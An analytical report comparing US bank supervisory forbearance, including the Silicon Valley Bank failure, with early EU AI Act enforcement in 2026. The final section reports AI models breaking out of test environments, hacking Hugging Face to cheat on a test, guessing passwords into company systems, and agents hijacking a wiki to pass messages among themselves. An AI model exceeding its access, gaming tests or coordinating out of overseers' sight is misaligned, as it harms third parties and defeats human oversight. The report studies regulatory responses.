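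The most recent changes relax the capital rules. Qualifying community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets, can opt for a simple leverage ratio, and OCC (2026) confirms that those above the required level count as well capitalised for prompt corrective action. In April 2026 regulators lowered that level from 9 to 8 per cent. Orrick InfoBytes' *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026) reports that they also doubled the grace period for banks that temporarily fall short, from two quarters to four, with a maximum of eight quarters in five years. An 8 per cent ratio is still well above the limits in prompt corrective action itself, so the change does not keep nearly insolvent banks open. But regulators have lengthened a waiting period while the proposals for earlier action remain unused. A separate rule has eased the leverage standards for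 the largest banks.

### The case for the rule

Regulators told GAO that the rule is useful even when it cannot save a bank. State officials often face strong local pressure to keep a bank open, and a federal deadline gives them a reason to refuse. The deadline also gives the FDIC notice that a failure is coming, so possible buyers have time to inspect the loans, which in the FDIC's experience leads to higher bids. The restrictions also stop the owners from taking money out or growing fast on brokered deposits, the main things that insolvent thrifts were free to do in the 1980s.

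The rule may have its largest effect on banks that never reach the lower categories. Suppose 100 banks are heading for the 4 per cent limit. Eighty raise capital to avoid the restrictions, and 15 of the other 20 fail. A study of only the 20 banks that entered the process would show a failure rate of 75 per cent, even though the rule may have helped save the other 80. GAO's count of 270 failures among 569 banks has the same limitation. It shows that the rule rarely rescues a bank that has already fallen below the limit, but not how many banks stayed above the limit because of the rule.

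Some evidence suggests that banks did respond this way. Steinbrink recalls that once regulators set the ratios, large banks' managers immediately began raising capital to stay well above them, mainly because they feared for their share prices. In September 1992 the FDIC expected the rule to affect 325 institutions with $230 billion in assets. A year later, fewer than 1 per cent of banks were in the three lowest categories, according to American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant*.

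The economy and bank profits were recovering as prompt corrective action took effect, and nobody has separated the effect of the recovery from that of the law. Gilbert doubted in 1992 that the law would give banks a new reason to hold capital, because supervisors were already imposing similar restrictions on most weak banks. Steinbrink agrees that the OCC's enforcement orders already contained nearly everything in the rule, but thinks the published ratios changed behaviour. Investors could see how close a bank was to a published limit, whereas a supervisor's informal agreements with a bank were confidential.

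It is also uncertain whether the restrictions make a weak bank safer. The economist Joe Peek points out that researchers can much more easily tell whether intervention was prompt than whether it was corrective. A bank ordered to shrink will find its good loans easiest to sell, so it may end up smaller but riskier.

The rule is weakest for the largest banks. Congress limited supervisors' freedom to delay, but it kept an exception to the least-cost rule for threats to the financial system, which covers the banks that supervisors would find hardest to close. GAO left 13 institutions out of its analysis because they had received government help and stayed open, and some of that help came under this exception. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital is more likely than a small one to get money or time.

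## What happens when a growing bank moves into a stricter supervisory tier?

US regulators sort banks by size as well as by capital, so a bank can face stricter supervision because it has grown, not only because it has lost money. This may happen in its most profitable years, and it is banking's closest parallel to an AI model that outgrows its classification. Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology start-ups and their investors, tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021 and moved into a stricter tier in 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023, before several of that tier's requirements had taken effect.

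The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank together with the state of California. The two main accounts of what went wrong are the *Executive Summary* of a review that Federal Reserve staff completed in April 2023 and the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog.

### How size determines the rules

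After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve applied stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital, cash reserves, stress tests and plans for an orderly failure. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. That July the Federal Reserve also raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

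Its "tailoring rule" of October 2019 then sorted groups above $100 billion into four categories:

- Category I contains the global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage.
- Category II contains other groups with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity.
- Category III contains groups with at least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain other exposures, such as short-term borrowing from financial markets.
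- Category IV, the least strict, contains the remaining groups with at least $100 billion.

A group enters Category IV when its average assets over four consecutive quarters reach $100 billion, so a brief jump in deposits does not change its tier. But the average lags well behind the current assets of a fast-growing bank. A bank with assets of $70 billion, $85 billion, $110 billion and $140 billion in successive quarters averages only $101 billion by the time its assets are 40 per cent over the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank's assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020. According to the inspector general, its average did not reach that level until the second quarter of 2021, and by June its assets were about $161 billion.

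Transition periods postponed the new duties further. Silicon Valley Bank's first capital plan was due in April 2022, and from July 2022 it had to run its own liquidity stress tests, which measure whether a bank could pay depositors who suddenly wanted their money. The Federal Reserve would have run its own stress test on the bank for the first time in 2024. Banks that crossed the threshold by the end of September 2021 became subject to that test in January 2023, but the Federal Reserve tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years.

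The Federal Reserve compared these requirements with those the bank would have faced if the 2018 law and the 2019 rules had never existed:

| Requirement | Under the 2019 rules | Under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| Federal Reserve stress test | From 2024, every two years | From 2020, every year |
| The bank's own liquidity stress test | Quarterly | Monthly |
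| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | From late 2023, at a reduced level | In full |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Bank may leave them out of capital | Count against capital |

The last two rows depend on the bank's foreign exposure, which passed the old limit of $10 billion in 2020. The bank might have kept that exposure lower if crossing the limit had brought stricter rules.

### From $50 billion to the run

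| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start of 2018 | The bank has just over $50 billion in assets. |
| End of 2019 | Assets are almost $70 billion. |
| 2020 | Supervisors cancel five examinations during the pandemic. Assets reach $113 billion by December. |
| February–March 2021 | The bank begins to move to the large-bank portfolio. The San Francisco Reserve Bank asks for 12 more staff. |
| May 2021 | The old team rates the bank 2 (satisfactory) overall and 1 (strong) for liquidity. |
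| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity but postpones a downgrade. |
| December 2021 | Assets reach $209 billion. |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
| August 2022 | The new team is fully staffed. The bank receives its first downgrade since at least 2017, to 3 overall. |
| November 2022 | Examiners find the bank's interest-rate models unreliable and plan a further downgrade. |
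| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. |
| 10 March 2023 | With another $100 billion in withdrawals pending, California closes the bank. |
| 2024 | The bank would have had its first Federal Reserve stress test. |

The run was far faster than those of 2008, when Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in 16 days. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

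These dates reflect three separate failings. Regulators had set the boundary between tiers too high for a bank like this one, supervisors took too long to transfer the bank between teams, and they did not act firmly on problems they had already found.

### A boundary set too high

The Federal Reserve estimates that raising the supervisory threshold to $100 billion delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Until 2021, the bank was in a portfolio of regional banks with at least $10 billion in assets. About three examiners worked on the bank full-time, and others joined for particular examinations.

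A statistical model suggested how many hours examiners should spend on the bank. Officials told the inspector general that the model had been built for community banks with less than $10 billion in assets and never tested on regional banks. For 2020 it recommended 3,920 hours, including 2,880 for loans and 50 for liquidity. Examiners spent 6,872 hours that year, fewer than in 2019, when the bank was much smaller. In 2022 the large-bank team spent 24,719 hours.

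The pandemic widened the gap. The Federal Reserve ranked the bank as low-risk because its customers were technology companies rather than hotels or restaurants. That was reasonable for its loans, but the danger was in its deposits, which were growing very fast and came from a small group of closely connected customers.

It is less certain that the old rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve estimates that in February 2023 the bank would have been about $14 billion short of the liquid assets that the full 30-day rule required. Depositors tried to withdraw ten times as much in two days, so another $14 billion would not have stopped the run. A stress test would have helped only if its scenario had included a sharp rise in interest rates. The better argument for the old rules is that they might have persuaded the bank's managers to buy fewer long-term bonds in the years before the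 run, because from 2020 onwards the bank would have faced yearly stress tests and, in time, had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter.

The bank would have passed the reduced version of the liquidity rule in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, so the rule would not have helped.

### A slow handover

Everyone involved could foresee the bank's move into the stricter tier. Its managers had hired consultants in 2020 to prepare for it, and they were forecasting further growth. Yet the San Francisco Reserve Bank did not request the extra supervisory staff until March 2021. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington approved half of the positions in May and the rest in June. The new team's leader started in June, but the team was not complete until August 2022, by which time the bank had grown by another $50 billion.

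The inspector general found that no bank had made this move since the post-crisis standards began, and that the Board had written no guidance on how to manage it. Supervisors were also afraid to start early because senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" large-bank standards to banks still below the threshold. As a result, the new team did not join any examinations before the move. The threshold protects small banks from excessive demands, but here it also stopped supervisors from preparing for a bank that was clearly going to outgrow it.

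The old team's favourable ratings then made the new team hesitate. In autumn 2021 it considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. But the team and its colleagues in Washington decided that they lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating given only a few months earlier, when the bank was smaller, and they postponed the ratings by six months.

Supervisors placed the bank too low even within the stricter tier. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a planning exercise, presented in September 2022, that put the bank in the lowest of the groups used to allocate examiners among large banks, so it received fewer examiners. The Board's own assessment that year still praised the San Francisco team's planning for the transition.

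The handover also came too late to affect the bank's growth. By the end of 2021, only weeks after the new team issued its first findings, the bank held $125 billion in securities. Supervisors could then press it to sell bonds, raise capital or find steadier funding, but they could no longer keep the risk from building up.

### Known problems left open

When the bank failed, it had 31 open safety findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had issued 15 of them in 2021 or earlier. Twelve were of the more serious type, which requires a bank to act immediately, and one of those had been open since June 2020.

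Few of these findings had consequences. In February 2021 supervisors told the bank they were preparing an enforcement action over its computer systems, then dropped it. According to the Federal Reserve's reviewers, staff believed policymakers would not pursue it. After the downgrade of August 2022, supervisors planned an informal agreement that would commit the bank's board to specific fixes. Several offices had to agree on the text, and it was still a draft when the bank failed.

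The delay in downgrading the bank mattered because some sanctions depend on the rating, which supervisors themselves assign. In September 2022, a month after the downgrade, the Federal Reserve declared the bank and its parent company not well managed, which restricted their acquisitions and required them to sign an agreement to correct the problems. If supervisors had issued the downgrade they discussed in autumn 2021, these restrictions could have come almost a year earlier.

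Interest-rate risk received even less attention. The bank had breached its own limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded to a breach by changing their model's assumptions, and that year they also removed the bank's hedges against rising rates. Examiners noticed weaknesses in three successive annual examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022. A separate surveillance team in Washington had put the parent company on a watch list that June. The examination team scheduled a full review of interest-rate risk for May 2023, but the bank failed in March.

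Some of this was forbearance. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which broke a federal regulation. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", but the Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that supervisors should have ordered an immediate remedy. In other cases supervisors did not see the risk. A common measure of stable funding excluded brokered deposits and large time deposits but counted start-ups' huge current accounts. The bank looked safe by that measure, although 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured and could be withdrawn in a day.

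### Why the capital triggers gave no warning

Prompt corrective action never applied, because the bank was well capitalised. At the end of 2022 its parent company's common equity ratio was 12.1 per cent, nearly twice the minimum for the top capital category. Supervisors had given the parent's capital the highest available rating that October.

The bank's losses were in bonds. A bond that pays $1.50 a year for eight years and then repays $100 is worth only about $83 if new $100 bonds pay $4 a year. A bank that says it will hold the old bond to maturity can still record it at $100, because it will eventually receive the full amount. That treatment makes sense only if depositors leave their money in the bank long enough.

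Short-term interest rates rose from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent between March and December 2022. By the end of the year, the bank had $15.2 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against reported equity of $15.5 billion. Deducting the losses, before any tax relief, would have reduced its equity to about $0.3 billion.

The pre-2019 rules would not have revealed this either, because they counted only the losses on bonds available for sale. Including those losses would have lowered the parent company's ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still far above every trigger. Even if the ratio had counted all the losses, the ladder would have been too slow, because it sets a 90-day deadline for closing a bank and depositors can empty one in two days.

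### The dispute over the cause

In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve listed the bank's managers first among the causes. It also blamed the lighter rules and a change in supervisory culture under Randal Quarles, who led supervision from 2017 to 2021. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no formal policy required this. The reviewers admitted that the effect on this bank was hard to judge. In the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), they also warned that they had worked for less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight.

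Others rejected that account. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises rather than the 2018 law. Davis Polk, a law firm, noted that the inspector general had not blamed Quarles's policies for a less assertive culture, and had blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only in the period when the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

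Michelle Bowman, the current head of supervision, commissioned a new review from the consultancy Starling and announced its initial findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the consultants concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. They attributed the delay to a long-standing culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and to confusion about who could make decisions. They did not think that tailoring had delayed supervisors' actions.

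The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, so outsiders cannot check its evidence. Both sides also have something to defend. Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Sanders, quoted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), pointed out that Bowman had voted for the deregulation and suggested that the new review was meant to shift blame. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that Quarles has done work for the consultancy. But the 2023 review was also internal, and Bowman's predecessor, who favoured stricter rules, commissioned it.

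The accounts conflict less than the argument suggests, because they explain different delays. Because of lighter rules, the bank stayed under regional supervision until 2021 and its first stress test was still a year away when it failed. Those rules do not explain why supervisors took so long to draft an agreement in 2022, since the bank was already in the stricter tier and supervisors had the power to act.

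Both reviews describe a culture in which examiners waited for more evidence than they needed, but give different reasons for it. Bowman argues that Quarles cannot be responsible because he left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. That doesn't settle the matter, because habits can outlast the person who encouraged them, and supervisors dropped the enforcement action over computer systems while he was still in charge. But Edward Kane's work supports the consultants' explanation, since he described the same incentive among supervisors in the 1980s, long before anyone had tailored the rules.

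### Changes since the failure

In 2023 the Biden administration urged regulators to restore the old rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets and to shorten the transition periods, according to KPMG's *Bank Regulatory Change* (2023). Since Bowman took charge of supervision in 2025, the Federal Reserve has concentrated on changing how supervisors work.

Starling Insights, a publication of the same consultancy, reports that under new operating principles, examiners are to focus on what Bowman calls "core and material financial risks". The inspector general's findings partly support this focus. The large-bank team was so occupied with the bank's procedures that it neglected its mounting losses. But the regional team had made the opposite mistake. It relied on the bank's excellent financial results and gave too little weight to its poor risk management, which was the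 only visible warning at the time.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also relaxed the consequences of a poor rating. A large holding company with one rating of "Deficient-1", the second lowest, now counts as well managed if its other two ratings are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had that combination in August 2022. Under the new rule, the parent's ratings alone would not have brought restrictions, though the bank's own rating of 3 still would have.

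Since the new review, examination teams must send the head office a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This addresses the fear of making a mistake, because examiners must now explain why they stayed silent, but it does not force anyone to act on the report. Bowman has also cut the Board's supervision division by about 30 per cent. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) describes her testimony, published on 30 November 2026, which presented the restructuring as a response to SVB's failure. A smaller staff may decide faster if fewer offices have to agree, but it may also take longer to assemble a team of 20 for the next bank that doubles in size within a year.

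## Are AI regulators delaying, and for the same reasons?

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the next four months it questioned dozens of companies but took no further public action. Forbearance explains little of this so far. The EU's legislators themselves postponed the high-risk duties, the AI Office has a small staff, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that companies are still testing. One episode does resemble forbearance, but it is too recent to compare with the long delays in banking.

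### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers during a run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, to cheat on a test. Anthropic found that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Google case from September, in which a Gemini model guessed passwords to enter three companies' systems.

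| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the scientific panel of 60 experts. |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin. |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information. |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson warns that it can restrict, withdraw or recall models. |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control. |
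| October | The AI Office sends formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. |
| By 24 November | The Commission has asked both companies for additional information. |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both could open in December or January. |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the August requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request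 and then a fine.

The October requests concerned the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed.

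In its latest reported position, as of 6 December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office took about three weeks to send its first requests and about ten weeks to ask formally about particular incidents. If it opens proceedings in December or January, it will have taken four to six months to do so. That is quicker than the delays of 12 to 18 months that Cole and White found for failing US banks.

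### What legislators postponed

Legislators caused the longest delay in the AI Act. Under the original Act, most high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Porter, the hypothetical recruitment chatbot, can therefore score applicants for another 16 months before its makers have to manage its risks or check its data under the Act.

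No supervisor is forbearing in Porter's case, because the law does not yet require any measure. But applicants are as exposed as they would be if an authority had ignored an existing duty. In a close banking precedent, the savings-and-loan crisis, the thrifts' regulator lowered the capital requirement as more thrifts fell short of it. Supervisors could then leave many weak thrifts alone without breaking any rule.

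The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, arguing that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards that translate the duties into engineering practice were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. Virkkunen had once opposed a delay, and MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that she insisted standards and national authorities must be ready.

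The Commission was partly responsible for the lack of preparation. The Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but it published only a draft, on 19 May.

Critics also attribute the delay to fears about competitiveness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that these fears had slowed the Act's implementation. Late standards and competitiveness fears could both explain the delay, and the final law gives some indication of how much each mattered. The Commission had proposed that the duties could start earlier if the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, which is a respectable aim, but late standards alone did not require them, and they prevent the duties from starting sooner if the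 standards arrive early.

### A unit of about 40 people

Staffing is a more convincing explanation for delay at the AI Office. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

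Even if the systemic-risk tier covered only the 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list, a unit of 40 would have three or four people for each. The Federal Reserve had about that many full-time examiners on Silicon Valley Bank before the large-bank team took over. The comparison is rough, because an AI developer has no loan book to inspect and the AI Office can also draw on its scientific panel and outside evaluators. But it suggests that the Office has enough staff to supervise many developers lightly or a few closely.

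National authorities supervise most AI systems, so their capacity matters too. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) notes that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

A small staff can itself result from reluctance to supervise. US banking agencies froze hiring in the early 1980s, during a political drive for lighter regulation, and then noticed fewer of the problems at banks. According to New York Times reporting, staff and budget constraints have hampered enforcement of the AI Act, but the reporting does not show that anybody kept the AI Office small to spare companies. It is also unclear from the staff numbers how much faster a larger office would have acted. Silicon Valley Bank's large-bank supervision team was complete seven months before the bank failed, but the team's agreement with the bank was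 still a draft when it failed.

### Are models in testing outside the Act?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. This exemption makes sense for a product law, since a model that never leaves the laboratory would normally harm nobody, but that assumption failed in the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the central question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

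The Commission thinks it has the powers it needs. It told Soares that the duties in the systemic-risk tier apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of pre-training to its retirement. A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

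Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a provider places something on the market. On a narrow reading, the lifecycle duties apply to a model's training only once the model is placed on the market. A developer that never releases its model would have no such duties for it at any stage.

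The Hugging Face breach tests both readings, because OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes as a released product available in Europe. If Sol was already on the market when it broke out, OpenAI can hardly rely on an exemption for testing before release. The Commission may therefore have a stronger case over Sol, even though Sol played the smaller part in the breach.

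The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception probably does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape is not that.

Suppose the maker of Tern, the hypothetical model just below the systemic-risk threshold, trains a much stronger successor, and a month before its planned launch the successor breaks into a hospital's computers. If the narrow reading is right and the maker then cancels the launch, the model will have done serious harm without ever belonging to a tier. An authority that did nothing would not be forbearing in that case, because it would have had no power to act. But until a court rules, the Commission can choose how far to press its own reading, and a cautious authority could cite the legal doubt as a reason to wait, much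 as bank supervisors cited the chance that interest rates would fall.

### Which delays look like forbearance?

The closest case to forbearance began in May 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, citing Euractiv, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file an incident report the Act required.

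The reporting duty existed in May, but the Commission could not fine a provider until August. By 6 December the Commission had known about the missing report for more than ten weeks and had announced no penalty. This could be the start of forbearance, or the Commission could still be preparing a case. A company has a right to answer before the Commission fines it, and the October requests covered every containment breach, which would include this one. Few people will call the interval a delay if the Commission opens proceedings in the next few weeks, but the evidence of forbearance will be much stronger if it drops the matter without giving reasons.

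The RubyGems case also seems to contradict the narrow reading of the testing exemption. If the Commission believes that OpenAI had to report an escape from a test, it already accepts that the Act covers at least some such escapes. It would then be harder for the Commission to cite legal doubt as a reason for not acting on the other incidents.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three campaign groups ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has enough legal power but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

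The Commission's replies have been firm in tone. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Until August the AI Office had taken an approach that Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, calls "very cooperative". That was practical because the Office could not compel anyone to answer, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also relied on informal agreements and polite findings long after they had stronger powers.

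The compute threshold involves a different kind of delay. It dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Forbearance means treating a firm too leniently, whereas an outdated threshold mostly results in firms being treated too strictly. It is lenient only towards efficient models that stay below it. However, ageing models in the tier also take up the AI Office's time, so a threshold that is too strict can still weaken supervision of the most dangerous models.

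### The US withdrawal order of June 2026

The US government has moved much faster, without any tiers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

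The legal publication Lawfare describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order of the same month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

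The episode shows that an authority can take a model off the market without a settled classification or years of preparation, provided the model runs on its maker's own computers. This counters one argument for delay. The Commission could not have done the same in June, because its powers had not yet taken effect.

Such speed has drawbacks. Anthropic could not have foreseen from any published threshold that it would have to withdraw the models, and no published threshold requires the Commerce Department to act next time. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose details of the AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the order prevented harm or only interrupted a safe product for 19 days.

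The studies of bank supervision give reason to be wary of relying on discretion alone. Thrift regulators in the 1980s and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had wide discretion too, and mostly used it to wait. An official who can act within three days can also decide not to act, and that decision may depend on who is in office. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk, yet his administration ordered the withdrawal.

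### Do the causes of bank forbearance apply?

Brown and Dinç found that governments were slower to close a weak bank when the country's other large banks were also weak. A similar problem could arise in AI, where few companies build frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported containment failures within about three months. If the Commission made all three withdraw their best models, European businesses would lose many of the leading ones at once, whereas they could easily replace a single provider.

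An authority might also decide that escapes are a shared technical problem rather than a sign of carelessness at one company. Kasa and Spiegel used this reasoning to argue for judging banks by comparison with their neighbours. The argument is fair about blame, but a hacked company suffers the same harm whether one developer or three made the mistake. There is little evidence that such reasoning has slowed the Commission, which has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in detail and may soon open proceedings against both. Having few companies to supervise also makes it easier for a small office to know them well.

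Political pressure over competitiveness is a better-supported cause, at least for the legislators' delay. The New York Times reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical harm it could do if other countries did not follow. Carnell described a similar political imbalance in banking.

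The pressure probably works differently in the two parts of the Act. Thousands of European companies make or use high-risk systems, so postponing those duties helps firms at home, whereas the companies that may face proceedings over the incidents are American. France and Germany once lobbied to keep their own start-ups below the compute threshold, but they have less reason to protect OpenAI. The US government opposes international AI regulation, and its resistance may take the place of domestic lobbying. If competitiveness were the main cause of delay at the AI Office, one would expect it to treat European developers more gently than American ones, but nobody outside the Office has the information to check this.

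Bank and AI regulators both rely on firms' own reports, and this similarity has the strongest evidence. Failing banks under-reported their bad loans, which helped to delay intervention. AI providers estimate their own training compute, test their own models and report their own incidents.

Two incidents over the summer showed how this can fail. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company disclosed it. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission has refused to say when OpenAI filed its report. In the Hugging Face case,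 the victim detected the intrusion itself, but nearly all the public details come from OpenAI.

The open letter therefore asks the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint channel for companies that build on others' models. Bank examiners have a stronger method, because they can visit a bank and read its loan files. The AI Office has comparable powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but by early December it had not publicly used the power to evaluate them.

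Self-reporting may be a greater weakness in AI than in banking. A banker who hides a bad loan usually knows it is bad, so an examiner can find the truth in the bank's files, but an AI developer may not know what its own agents have done. Uuk notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel discussed the same problem on 9 October. If these models are harder to monitor, even an honest provider will leave out incidents it failed to detect.

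Nobody has yet tested whether concerns about reputation or careers cause AI regulators to delay. Most models in the systemic-risk tier enter it automatically by crossing the 10^25 threshold, so officials have made few classification decisions that they might be reluctant to reverse. But the Commission has said publicly that its existing rules are sufficient, which could make it awkward to admit later that they are not. Testing whether AI officials avoid decisions that might upset a future employer would require years of records.

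### How AI supervision differs from bank supervision

US law fixes the capital ratio at which a supervisor must prepare to close a bank, but there is no equally precise, agreed measure of when an AI model has become too dangerous. Under the code of practice, providers must report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Neither deadline clearly applied in the wiki case, for example, because nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

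Counting incidents would not solve the problem. If one developer has three escapes in 1,000 tests and another has one in 100, the first has more incidents but a lower escape rate, at 0.3 per cent against 1 per cent. A supervisor who acted on the count would punish the more careful company and give every developer a reason to test less. Capital ratios are imperfect too, as Silicon Valley Bank showed, but supervisors and banks at least have a common measure to argue about.

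AI also has no insurance fund that bears the losses. The FDIC pays when a bank fails, so it has a financial interest in closing troubled banks early, and it charges banks premiums while they are healthy. No public body has to pay when an AI agent hacks a company. Suppose a developer is worth 100 and releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing damage of 10,000. The expected damage is 10, but the owners can lose at most the 100 their company is worth, so their expected loss is 0.1. Victims would bear almost all the rest.

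The owners of an AI developer are in a position somewhat like that of an insolvent bank's owners, except that the developer is thriving and may take risks because the rewards for leading the field are so large. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, similarly thinks that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI encourage risk-taking.

The absence of a fund also makes delay harder to study. Nearly every estimate of what forbearance cost in the United States depends on the FDIC's records of its losses on each failed bank. Without similar records for AI, a regulator could keep acting too late for years and nobody could calculate the cost. No official would be responsible for explaining losses to legislators either, and such explanations eventually pushed Congress to act in 1991.

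Even a short delay in regulating an open-weight AI model can have permanent effects. By contrast, a receiver who takes over a failed bank a year late can still stop it from making more bad loans. The Commission can likewise order a provider to withdraw a model that runs on the provider's own servers, and the US order of June shows that this can happen almost overnight. But once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep copies and run them on their own machines. A recall would stop further official downloads but leave those copies in use, so an authority that waits until after release has lost its strongest measure.

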